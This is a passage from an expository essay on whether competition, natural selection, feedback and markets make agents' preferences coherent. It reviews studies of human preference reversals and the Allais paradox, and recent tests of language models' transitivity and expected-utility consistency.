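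Many inconsistencies cost an agent a fixed sum instead of a fraction of its wealth, so competition may never remove it. The agent with circular preferences among three items lost a sixth of a cent per step to random offers. Suppose it and a coherent rival each start with $100 and earn 0.01% on their savings at each step. The present value of all its future fees is $16.67, so its wealth falls toward 83% of its rival's but no lower. To drive it out, exploiters would have to charge more as it got richer. When competition among sellers has reduced their margin to zero, as for Laibson's man who trades food between days, the inconsistent agent loses no wealth to them.

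The economist Scott Condie studied traders whose preferences conflict with expected utility. Such a trader might think the chance of rain is between 40% and 60% and judge every bet by whichever probability in that range makes it look worst, which violates the sure-thing principle. When a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 50 cents, he won't buy it, because it may be worth only 40 cents, and he won't sell it, because it may be worth 60.

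According to Blume and Easley, Condie found that these traders can survive alongside accurate expected utility maximizers if the economy's total wealth stays the same whatever happens, because they avoid risk and so lose nothing. But if total wealth varies, for example because rain affects the harvest, someone has to bear that risk, and whoever does earns a reward. Expected utility maximizers with correct beliefs earn it and drive the cautious traders out, provided that the truth lies inside the cautious traders' range.

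Coherence doesn't guarantee survival either. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays even money. A gambler who cares only about his average winnings will stake everything on every toss. His preferences are coherent, but he has only a 0.6% chance of still having money after ten tosses.

Compare the coherent gambler with a bettor who would rather stake 10% of his wealth than 20%, 20% than 30%, and 30% than 10%. Before each toss, this bettor has to choose between two of these stakes, picked at random. His preferences are circular, but his wealth typically doubles every 42 tosses. He falls behind someone who always stakes 20%, the amount that makes wealth grow fastest, because her wealth doubles every 34 tosses. His wealth relative to hers halves about every 200 tosses, but after that many tosses the coherent gambler is almost certainly bankrupt.

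Blume and Easley draw the same conclusion from their earlier work on trading rules. Wealth moves to the traders with the highest expected growth rate, and traders who break the axioms can drive out rational traders whose wealth grows more slowly. Their theorem about patience and beliefs avoids this problem partly by assuming that every trader has an overwhelming reason not to end up with nothing, which excludes the gambler. This kind of competition therefore pushes traders toward valuing wealth by its logarithm, not toward coherence in general.

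Firms can face the same problem. Dutta and Radner, whose work the survey also describes, found that firms maximizing the expected value of their future dividends almost surely fail within a finite time, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of surviving forever. If new firms are varied enough, almost none of the firms that survive for a long time will have been maximizing profits.

The argument that a few lucky winners will make a whole group of reckless traders rich works only if the number of traders is infinite. Blume and Easley make this point about a well-known argument that traders who act on meaningless information survive as a group. Suppose 1,000 gamblers start with $1 each and repeatedly bet everything, double or nothing, on their own coins, with a 60% chance of winning each toss. After ten tosses, about six of them have $1,024 each, so the group has about six times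 its original wealth. But after 20 tosses, there is a 96% chance that nobody has anything.

### Spreading through a population

Living things compete by leaving offspring, and the arithmetic is similar. Suppose one individual in a population of N has a heritable trait that gives its carriers 1 + s offspring for every one that others leave. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by about 1 + s. The ratio starts near 1/N and has to reach about N before nearly everyone has the trait, so

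generations needed ≈ 2 ln(N)/s.

For a population of 10,000 and an advantage of 0.1%, this gives about 18,400 generations. That estimate applies only to traits that succeed. By a standard approximation, a new trait with this advantage has a probability of about 2s, or one in 500, of not being lost by chance in its first generations.

Chance also matters later. If half of the 10,000 individuals have the trait, luck typically changes the number of carriers by about 50 in one generation, while an advantage of 0.1% adds only 2.5. Lucky and unlucky generations partly cancel out, so the advantage's total effect matches that of luck after about 400 generations, when each has changed the number by about 1,000. With an advantage of 0.01%, or 1/N, this would take 40,000 generations. Luck alone would usually have eliminated one of the two types by then, because that takes about 14,000 generations on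 average. So chance decides the outcome when the advantage is below about 1/N.

Both estimates assume that the advantage stays constant. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) tested a related assumption, that the advantage of one strain over another can be predicted from how each competes with a reference strain. If one strain has a 5% advantage over the reference and another has a 3% advantage, the first should have a 2% advantage over the second. In several combinations, the measured advantage differed significantly from this kind of prediction, typically by around 20% in either direction. An advantage over one rival may therefore not hold against another, or when the rival is rare. The advantage from running money pumps could also change, because exploiters who have ruined most of their victims may find the rest too hard to locate.

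The type that spreads can also violate the independence axiom. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012) argues that behaviour can be irrational for an individual but not for a population. Suppose birds live for one year and nest either in a valley or on a plateau, and wet and dry years are equally likely. A valley nest produces 3.2 young in a dry year and none in a wet one, while a plateau nest produces 3 in a wet year and none in a dry one.

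A bird that maximized its expected number of young would always choose the valley, which averages 1.6 young against the plateau's 1.5. But a family of such birds would die out in the first wet year. A large family whose members choose at random, half in each place, multiplies by 1.6 in dry years and 1.5 in wet ones. Its members behave as if they preferred a coin toss between the valley and the plateau to either place, a preference that the independence axiom rules out.

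### Choices that only look intransitive

Strategies that maximize an animal's fitness can also produce apparent violations of transitivity, as Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) showed in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*. This happens because an option can insure the animal against a run of bad luck even when the animal doesn't choose it.

An animal might choose a rich but unreliable food source when a poor, reliable one is also available, since it can fall back on the reliable food if it starts to go hungry. It might avoid the same risky food when the alternative is less dependable. The value of the risky food depends on what other food is available, so the animal's choices between different pairs of foods need not fit a single ranking.

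Time can have a similar effect. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, a report on later work by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, gives the example of a developer who renovates one house at a time. Suppose house A brings a profit of $20,000 in four months and house B brings $60,000 in ten. If only these two kinds of house exist, B is better, at $6,000 a month against $5,000. Now suppose a third kind, which brings $100,000 in four months, is for sale half the times she looks for a house. She should buy it whenever she can. When she can't, choosing A gives her a long-run average of $15,000 a month, while choosing B gives her only about $11,400, because a ten-month project makes her miss too many of the best houses.

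She maximized the same thing in both towns, though an observer who saw her choose B in one and A in the other might conclude that her preferences were inconsistent. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004) gives another reason why choices can look inconsistent. An option's value also depends on the animal's state, so a bird that is hungrier in one test than in another may choose differently without being inconsistent.

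Not every cycle has such an explanation. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (2019) describes tests in which worms chose between smells. At certain doses they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The researchers ruled out the possibility that each worm had a consistent ranking and only the majority's choices were circular. But they had to adjust the doses to produce the full cycle reliably. If worms seldom meet that combination of doses in nature, the cycle may have reduced their number of offspring very little.

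Mate choice directly affects the number of offspring, and Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* that male flies choose consistently. The males ranked females from a range of genetic lines in a single order, and their choices helped them produce as many offspring as possible. The contrast fits the idea that natural selection removes the most harmful inconsistencies, though one study of worms and one of flies can't establish it.

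### Why humans are still inconsistent

The population formula makes it less surprising that, as Grace observed, evolution has not made humans coherent. A trait that made people more coherent and gave them 0.1% more children would take 18,400 generations to spread, or 460,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years, so it might still be spreading. The benefit of answering Allais's test consistently could be much smaller, because people rarely face such choices. In a population of 10,000, a benefit below 0.01% would have little effect on whether the trait spreads.

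Evidence from humans may also lead us to underestimate the pressure toward coherence. If hypocrisy has helped social animals, as Grace suggests it might, honest and consistent people could have had fewer children.

Competition among programs could be faster because their generations can be shorter. If a company replaced its worse-performing programs with copies of better ones once a day, 18,400 generations would take about 50 years, and if it did so every hour, about two. The company would still be selecting for whatever it measured, so coherence would spread only if the more coherent programs scored higher. Grace expects competition to act even on systems that have nothing like preferences. She thinks it would probably push them toward consistently valuing the resources they need to survive, a much narrower kind of coherence than the axioms require.

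## What happened when people were exploited or given feedback

Evolution hasn't made people's choices coherent, but people can learn within a lifetime, or even an hour. To test whether such learning makes choices more coherent, experimenters have charged people for inconsistencies or let them repeat a decision and see the results. A subject who stops losing money may have changed her preferences, the prices she states, or only her answer to the kind of offer that cost her money.

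### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Many of these experiments use an inconsistency called preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between two bets and later to bid for each one separately. One bet had a higher chance of winning, and the other had a larger prize. People who chose the safer bet often bid more for the other one.

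*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) used a safer bet with an 81% chance of £4 and a long shot with a 19% chance of £18. Suppose a man prefers the safer bet, but would pay £5 for the long shot and sell the safer bet for £3.50. An exploiter can sell him the long shot for £5, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for £3.50, leaving him with no bet and £1.50 less than he started with. If his prices show what the bets are worth to him, his preferences are circular.

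Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the cause was how people price a bet. In their account, people start from the prize and adjust downward for the chance of not winning it. A long shot needs a large adjustment, so if people adjust too little, they price it too high. Choosing directly between two bets doesn't require setting a price, so this error doesn't arise.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. They wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort" lie behind even the simplest human choices. They paid subjects according to their answers, but the reversals remained about as common.

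In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz later reanalysed the existing experiments and disagreed. They found that when the payments rewarded people for stating their true prices, stable preferences with random errors fitted the answers as well as any model could. Random errors can produce more reversals in one direction than the other. If 80 out of 100 people prefer the safer bet, everyone chooses the bet they prefer, and 30% of each group put the higher price on the other bet, there will be 24 reversals of the usual kind and six of the opposite kind.

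Random mispricing can't explain every experiment, though. In the study by Loomes and colleagues, 99 of the 175 subjects chose the long shot. If they had made pricing errors as often as those who chose the other bet, the opposite reversal would have been more common. Instead, 49 subjects showed the usual reversal and 10 showed the opposite one, based on the selling prices they first stated.

### When the experimenter runs the pump

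If people make these reversals by mistake, losing money on them might teach them to stop. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, studied preference reversals under arbitrage, in which someone profits from the difference between two prices. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, also made subjects lose money on reversals, by forcing those whose choices and prices conflicted to make a cycle of losing trades. Subjects who repeated the same tasks and lost money on each reversal quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit.

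The compulsion matters because Chu and Chu's subjects, unlike Mr S., couldn't refuse to trade, so they had to change either their choices or their prices. Loomes and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, people rarely meet such an obvious money pump except in a confidence trick. They suspect that most people protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, which don't make their preferences consistent.

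People who had lost money on one set of bets also avoided exploitable answers on a new set. *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) tested whether this lesson would carry over to a setting with no exploiter. Subjects faced market-like discipline in one setting and valued lotteries in another, where inconsistency lost them no money. Some of these lotteries were hypothetical and offered experiences instead of money, such as a chance of seeing a grizzly bear. Reversals became less common in this second setting too.

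Subjects became consistent mainly by lowering their prices for the long shot. We would expect this if they had always preferred the safer bet and had merely overpriced the long shot, but also if they had learned only that naming a high price for a long shot is a bad idea.

A later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, which Loomes and colleagues describe, gives some support to the cruder lesson. After a money pump, subjects also lowered their prices for low-probability bets that they valued in isolation. Those prices may have become more sensible, but the change didn't correct a preference reversal, since a reversal requires a second bet to compare.

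The same experiment tested whether people have to lose money to learn. Cherry and Shogren taught some subjects about money pumps with hypothetical examples, and this had effects similar to those of losing money. Grace's first route, in which an agent notices waste and reforms itself, can therefore be faster in people than any estimate based on exposure and margin would suggest, if someone points out the problem.

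### Watching the bets play out

Preference reversals involve prices, but feedback can also affect choices directly. In the adapted version of Allais's test, many people switch from the safer bet to the riskier one when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor.

Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006), in *Learning in the Allais Paradox*, tested whether the Allais pattern survives practice. According to their data page, each participant made fifteen choices, and only one group received feedback. Choices converged on expected utility when people could learn from both thought and experience, but converged less when they could learn only from thought.

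Van de Kuilen and Wakker conclude that people are less irrational in Allais's test than many think, because genuine preferences should be measured after proper learning. Their subjects changed their choices, which is better evidence that their preferences changed than a lower price for a long shot would be.

But nobody used a money pump on these subjects, so their inconsistency cost them nothing. They may have learned which bets tend to pay more, and become consistent as a by-product. *The Thirty Problems Studied in Experiment 1*, a table of results from a different experiment, shows how this could happen. In one problem, people chose between 3 units of money for certain and an 80% chance of 4. In another, they chose between a 25% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of 4. The second problem divides both chances by four, so under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the 3 in one problem should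 prefer it in the other.

| Share choosing the chance of 4 | No feedback | First block with feedback | Last block with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4 | 42% | 57% | 65% |
| A 25% chance of 3, or a 20% chance of 4 | 61% | 62% | 62% |

Feedback closed the gap by leading people to choose the riskier option more often in the first problem, where it pays 3.2 on average. Their choices in the second problem hardly changed. The change was fast, with 15 of the 23 percentage points coming in the first block with feedback.

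These totals can hide a lot of inconsistency. If each person's answers to the two problems were unrelated, about 46% of the pairs of answers in the last block would still conflict, compared with 52% before feedback. The change may also have come from one bias offsetting another. People who learn from experience often give rare events too little weight, which could have made the one-in-five chance of winning nothing seem less important.

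Seeing results also affects preference reversals. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* compares hypothetical gambles with gambles that the experimenters played. Stable preferences with random errors could not explain people's answers about the hypothetical gambles. When the experimenters played the gambles, even without paying anyone, the answers were consistent with that explanation. The paper suggests this was because people could keep score, which gave them something to maximize.

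### Years of trading

Professional traders get far more practice than anyone can get in a laboratory. List and Haigh (2005), in *A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders*, gave Allais's test to students and to traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. Some people in both groups answered inconsistently, but the traders did so less often. People who avoid this inconsistency may be more likely to become traders, so the difference doesn't show how much the traders had learned from practice.

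More evidence concerns the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Someone who would pay £3 for a mug but wants £5 to sell it is hard to money-pump, because she mostly keeps what she has. Like the agent that never traded its pizza topping, she loses by missing good trades.

The economist John List studied the endowment effect in 2003 in a real market for sports cards. The gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among people who had traded the most. The traders with no significant endowment effect made six or more trades a month and had typically done so for several years. But experience doesn't remove every anomaly in this market. In 2002 List had found professional card dealers making "more is less" errors, in which people value a bundle less than a smaller bundle it contains.

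An experimenter has to assign market experience to separate its effect from the traits of the people who seek it. List and Millimet ran such an experiment with more than 380 people aged 6 to 18 in *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality* (2005). They checked the subjects' purchases for contradictions, as Echenique and colleagues did with supermarket shoppers. Not everyone followed the assignment, so List and Millimet could only put limits on the size of the effect. In an earlier paper, *The Market* (2004), they reported considerable evidence that markets make people more rational.

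The kind of experience also matters. Humphrey, Lindsay and Starmer (2012) let some people consume the goods they might later own and let others practise choosing between goods. Consuming the goods did not change the endowment effect, but practice at choosing made people more willing to trade. So the change probably doesn't come from learning how much one likes the goods. People may instead be learning to treat a swap as normal, which would change how they respond to offers to swap but not their tastes.

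### An anomaly that fades and one that doesn't

Loomes and colleagues compared the endowment effect and preference reversal in the same people. They divided 175 students into 33 groups of five or seven. Each group took part in four auctions, one to buy and one to sell each of two bets, and repeated each auction six times. The middle price in the group became the market price. After every round, the students learned the market price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose once between the two bets. The researchers then drew one decision at random and carried it out.

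| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average selling price of the long shot | £5.39 | £4.14 |
| Average buying price of the long shot | £3.93 | £3.61 |
| Average selling price of the safer bet | £3.49 | £3.15 |
| Average buying price of the safer bet | £2.90 | £2.75 |
| Usual and opposite reversals, by selling prices | 49 and 10 | 42 and 19 |
| Usual and opposite reversals, by buying prices | 39 and 10 | 41 and 12 |

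For the long shot, the average gap between an individual's selling and buying prices fell from £1.46 to £0.53. The gap in market prices fell from £1.65 to £0.20, which was no longer significantly different from zero. The average market price for selling the long shot fell by £1.57 over the six rounds, and nearly three quarters of that fall had happened by the third round.

But preference reversals showed no comparable decline. The total measured with selling prices went from 59 to 61, and the total measured with buying prices went from 49 to 53. A money pump would also have remained just as profitable. If a student preferred the safer bet and stated the average prices, an exploiter in the first round could sell her the long shot for £3.93, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for £3.49, making 44 pence. At the sixth-round prices of £3.61 and £3.15, he would make 46 pence.

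The reason may be that trading in a market corrects only the errors that lose people money. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to someone who bids £5 for it. If the market price is £4, she pays £1 too much and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £2.50, she still gets a bargain, and if it is £6, she buys nothing. In either case, she has no reason to change her bid.

People who bid low or ask high to get a better deal can learn that this makes them miss good trades. In this experiment, people who overvalued long shots got no such feedback, because nobody played the bets between rounds. The market price didn't reveal the error either, because the other bidders also overvalued long shots.

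The students chose between the bets only once, so only the prices changed between rounds. Loomes and colleagues doubt that repeating the choice would have removed the reversals. In other experiments, people became more cautious over a long series of choices between lotteries, and choosing the safer bet more often would have produced more of the usual reversals.

### Learning that goes too far

Other auctions did reduce preference reversals. The economists James Cox and David Grether ran repeated auctions in 1996 in which the second-lowest asking price set the market price. By the fifth round, subjects' prices generally agreed with their choices, and the usual reversal was no longer more common than its opposite.

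Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that this kind of success can be temporary. In their two experiments, moderate market experience eliminated the usual reversal, but further experience produced the opposite one, in which people choose the long shot but put a higher price on the safer bet.

They also found strong evidence that people lowered their bids after bad outcomes, which could explain both results. Suppose a woman prefers the long shot and would pay £5 for it and £3 for the safer bet. The long shot has a 19% chance of winning, so it loses about four times in five. If she cuts her price for it by 50 pence after every loss, it will fall below £3 after five losses, creating a reversal. If she preferred the safer bet instead, her original prices would already be a reversal, and the same cuts would remove it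 without creating another. She cuts her price because she lost, whether or not her prices match her preferences, so nothing makes her stop when they match.

This also makes the evidence on transfer harder to interpret. Cherry and colleagues' subjects became consistent by lowering the same price, so they too might have overshot with more practice.

### Whether markets reveal preferences or shape them

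When experience does make prices more consistent, people might be discovering what they wanted all along, or they might be copying the market. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, ran an experiment in 2003 to separate these explanations. They called the second one shaping, in which people with vague preferences may move their price toward the last market price, although it carries no information about how much they value the bet. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed as the auctions went on, but the experiment also produced direct evidence of shaping.

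Shaping can look like learning because of the way many auctions set prices. When the second-highest bid sets the price for buyers, that price is above what most of them offered, so buyers who copy it raise their bids. When the second-lowest asking price sets the price for sellers, sellers who copy it ask for less. The gap between buying and selling prices then shrinks even if nobody has learned anything about their own preferences.

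In a 2001 experiment with coffee mugs, Knetsch, Tang and Thaler found that repeated trading could shrink or widen the endowment effect, depending on which bidder set the price. In ten-person auctions where the second price set the market price, buying prices rose over time and selling prices fell. When the ninth price set it, buying prices fell and selling prices rose.

Shaping doesn't account for all the evidence. In the 2007 auctions, the middle trader's price set the market price. Traders who copied the market price would move their own prices toward the middle trader's, but the middle trader would have no reason to change. The gap in market prices still nearly disappeared, so at least that part of the change looks like the correction of costly errors. Shaping is a more serious problem for Cox and Grether's result, because their subjects' asking prices did follow earlier market prices.

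Researchers also disagree about how common shaping is. Braga and colleagues found little sign of it, and List and Shogren found only a small effect, which disappeared when people had fuller information about the goods. But in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) changed the prices people expected, and this affected both their valuations and the market prices. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between one round's price and the next round's bids, because the experimenters controlled the price cue. Valuations also shifted when different markets happened to produce different prices.

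A person can become more consistent without getting closer to any preference she had before. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in 2003 that an arbitrary number can influence how much people say a good is worth, and that this influence persists when they trade in repeated markets. Two people with the same tastes who start with different numbers could therefore settle on different prices after the same number of rounds.

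## How coherent language models are now

Language models are easier to test for coherence than people. A researcher can ask the same model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation, so earlier questions can't affect later answers. Some researchers have tested models' preferences this way, and others have tested the probabilities models state. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

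### Forced choices and fitted utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected descriptions of 500 possible events, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid hitting Earth. They showed 23 models two events at a time and asked which one they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the events, so the result for each pair was the percentage of times a model chose each event.

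They then looked for utilities that would explain these percentages. They assumed that the utility of an event x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its average. Suppose three events have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that a language model will choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If it chose the first over the third only 60% of the time, the utilities would fit its choices badly.

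Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had fewer cycles, and their fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, preferences among three random events formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for an agent that answers by tossing a coin.

More capable models also came closer to maximizing expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues used the models' choices to estimate the utility of lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The difference was smaller in more capable models, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average utility of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

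The newest models in this study dated from December 2024, but later work found a similar trend. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares how 20 models chose between questions from Quora. The more capable models' choices tended to form cycles less often. The correlation was −0.67, so differences in capability account for about 45% of the variation.

More capable models weren't more coherent in every respect, though. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Suppose an agent divides the value of any sum by 1 + 0.2n when it has to wait n months. It prefers $100 now to $115 in a month, which is worth only about $96 to it. But it prefers $115 in 13 months to $100 in 12 months. If it keeps discounting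 this way, it will plan to wait for the $115 and then change its mind a year later, like Laibson's man who traded food between days.

### Ties that look like cycles

Some models answer "A" whichever option comes first. GPT-4o did this when choosing between a car and $3,000, although it reliably took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the habit as a way to express indifference when the only possible answers are "A" and "B". They therefore count it as a 50% chance of choosing each option, and found the fitted utilities then predicted the models' other choices better.

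But a model that was indifferent among three events would then appear to have a cycle 25% of the time, even though indifference satisfies the axioms. Part of the decline in cycles may therefore come from larger models having fewer ties or choosing by position less often. *AI Revealed Preferences* gives some support for this. Without the models with a strong position bias, the correlation for the Quora questions weakened to −0.60, and a correlation based only on the models' rank order was no longer statistically significant. For choices between workplace tasks, the remaining correlation was −0.25, which could easily be chance. The paper still treats the results for all the models as more representative, arguing that the cause of a cycle shouldn't matter.

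Forced choices also can't distinguish a tie, where the model values two options equally, from a gap, where it has no ranking of them, unless the researchers improve one option slightly, for example by offering GPT-4o the car or $3,010. The three sums in the published example are too far apart for this test. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the greater decisiveness of larger models as a sign of emerging completeness, but a model that has to pick a letter will pick one whether or not it has a preference.

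Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the high-level findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they gave a model a third option, which was to say it was indifferent.

### When wording and order change the answer

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they measured depended on how they asked the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and put them after long extracts from software projects. The utilities from these variants correlated strongly for GPT-4o and a smaller version of it.

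Khan and colleagues found much less stability when they gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. When they reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of the words, all five models changed some of their answers. The average shift was often larger than the typical difference between people in different countries.

These results are compatible. If a list of outcomes includes both an asteroid impact and a free kayak, the estimated utilities will be similar under almost any wording of the questions, because most of the differences between outcomes are so large. Different wording can still change preferences between outcomes with close utilities, and an exploiter would look for those cases.

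*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests language models' coherence with 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome in order. Across the models, a steadily rising or falling curve explained an average of 93% of the variation in how often each version won. But the models averaged only 59.5% on a strict test of whether every step went the right way, whereas a coherent evaluator would score close to 100%. Some of the models' choices contradicted their own statements about which version was better, so unclear descriptions can't explain all the failures.

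Language models are also only partly coherent on moral questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests five models on 12 sets of choices each, varying the seriousness of the situations and the order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 cases, a single ranking of moral principles fitted the model's choices. The model followed its ranking at least nine times in ten in only eight of those 36. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking fitting its choices in 10 of its 12 sets.

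### One ranking or several

A model that gives different answers to the same question might have one ranking and make random errors, which is the assumption behind the fitted utilities, or it might switch between rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that models switch. This affects how we should interpret tests of transitivity, because a model can pass some of them even if its ranking changes from one answer to the next.

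*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied two tests of transitivity to ten of Meta's Llama models. The models chose between pairs of bets from earlier experiments on people, such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5 and an 11 in 24 chance of $4. The weaker test checks whether the choices a model makes most often form a cycle. The mixture test checks whether each answer could come from a complete ranking of the bets, even if the ranking changes between answers.

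Across 60,000 choices, Song and colleagues found strong evidence of a violation in only 11 of 600 tests. Ten of the 11 were failures of the mixture test, which checks whether a model's choices could come from drawing a ranking at random each time. A model can fail this test without having a cycle. For example, if a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time, its majority choices consistently rank A first, B second and C third. But at least 80% of the rankings it drew would have to put A above B and B above C, so it would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

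A model can also pass the mixture test and still be open to a money pump. Suppose it uses three rankings equally often: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two times in three. If it picks a ranking at random for every offer, an exploiter can charge a cent to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, and collect two thirds of a cent per offer on average. A low failure rate on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from exploitation.

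All 11 violations were in versions of Llama that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions, seven of them in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training may be responsible. But the original versions may have passed because they chose bets by the order in which they were listed. A model that always names the first bet would choose each bet half the time once the researchers combined both orders, so it wouldn't fail either test. Further training could produce violations just by giving such a model definite preferences.

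### Testing each axiom

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four VNM axioms. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | Test |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Choose between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, and give the same answer when their order changes |
| Transitivity | Compare three options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and letting someone die, or staying silent and letting someone die |
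| Continuity | Choose between $20 for certain and a chance of $30 with $10 otherwise, and switch only once as the chance rises from 0% to 100% |
| Independence | Compare two lotteries, and keep the same preference after mixing both with a third |

Many models often broke the axioms when they answered immediately, but models that wrote out their reasoning first broke them consistently less often. Andrews also cites this study as evidence that violations are widespread but fall substantially with more reasoning.

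However, the prompts for continuity and independence told the models to maximize their monetary gain. A model that followed this instruction and calculated correctly would pass both tests, even if it would have chosen differently without the instruction. In the published example for independence, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is plainly better, so most people who give the Allais answers would pass too.

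An agent that refuses every risk, however small, would also pass the continuity test. It would take the certain $20 until the chance of $30 reached 100%, so it would switch only once.

The results for completeness and transitivity are more informative, because the models didn't always have a stated goal. But it isn't always clear which preference a test has measured. In an example from Tak and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked to choose between $20 and $30. It reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent", because it couldn't actually receive money, and then chose the $30.

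Without instructions, models that reasoned usually chose the option with the higher average payoff. This is coherent, but they may have been treating the question as an arithmetic problem. A short prompt could change this preference. When Tak and colleagues told the model they studied most closely to act frightened, it stopped gambling altogether, but its compliance with the axioms fell only slightly.

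### Stable order, unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied the choices models make without any written reasoning. They asked twelve models to choose among investments that differed in average return and risk, such as an average return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, or 12% with a standard deviation of 20%, and to answer with a single letter.

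Before a language model produces a letter, it calculates a score for each possible one. If the scores for A and B are u(A) and u(B), then between those two letters it chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))/τ)),

where τ is a setting called temperature that controls how random the output is. For open models, Buchanan and Foster could read these scores directly, so they could measure the strength of a preference from a single answer. For closed models they had to estimate it from repeated choices.

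The models were nearly perfect on transitivity and on responding smoothly to gradual changes in risk and return. They also reliably rejected an investment when another was better on both risk and return. They did worse when an irrelevant feature of the menu changed. Moving an option to another position could change its score, as could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others.

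Suppose a change of position lowers A's score relative to B's by 0.5, and the temperature is 1. If A was ahead by 2, the model's chance of choosing A falls from 88% to 82%, so it still prefers A. If A was ahead by only 0.2, the chance falls from 55% to 43%, and the preference reverses. This is why Buchanan and Foster find that the models' rankings are fairly stable while the strength of their preferences isn't.

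An exploiter who controls the menu could still profit when a model values two items about equally. For example, a model might value two items equally but add $1 to whichever is listed first. The exploiter could repeatedly offer to swap the model's item for the other one for 60 cents, listing the new item first each time. The model would keep paying, even though its ranking would look consistent in any fixed layout. The exploiter could charge no more per swap than the first position is worth to the model.

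Buchanan and Foster's names for two of their tests can be misleading. "Completeness" measures whether the model answers with one of the listed letters, which it could do without being able to rank the options. "Independence of irrelevant alternatives" adds options to a menu, while the VNM independence axiom concerns mixing lotteries, so their tests don't cover the Allais pattern either.

### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

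Consistent answers show a coherent agent only if they reflect something that guides its actions. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These answers are still stated preferences rather than actions.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) uses a harder test. It offers models outcomes that their earlier choices suggested they preferred, and checks whether their work improves. No model's work reliably improved. Urging the models to make an effort did improve their work, so they weren't already doing their best.

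This is a problem for the idea that coherence pressure produced the rankings. If a preference between two outcomes doesn't affect what a model does to get them, an inconsistency in that preference is unlikely to make the model lose anything outside a questionnaire. The models may still have goals, since a model may work toward the task in its prompt and ignore a promised reward. Andrews also cites work by Chadwick and others in which language models were vulnerable to both Dutch books and money pumps.

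### Betting against a model's forecasts

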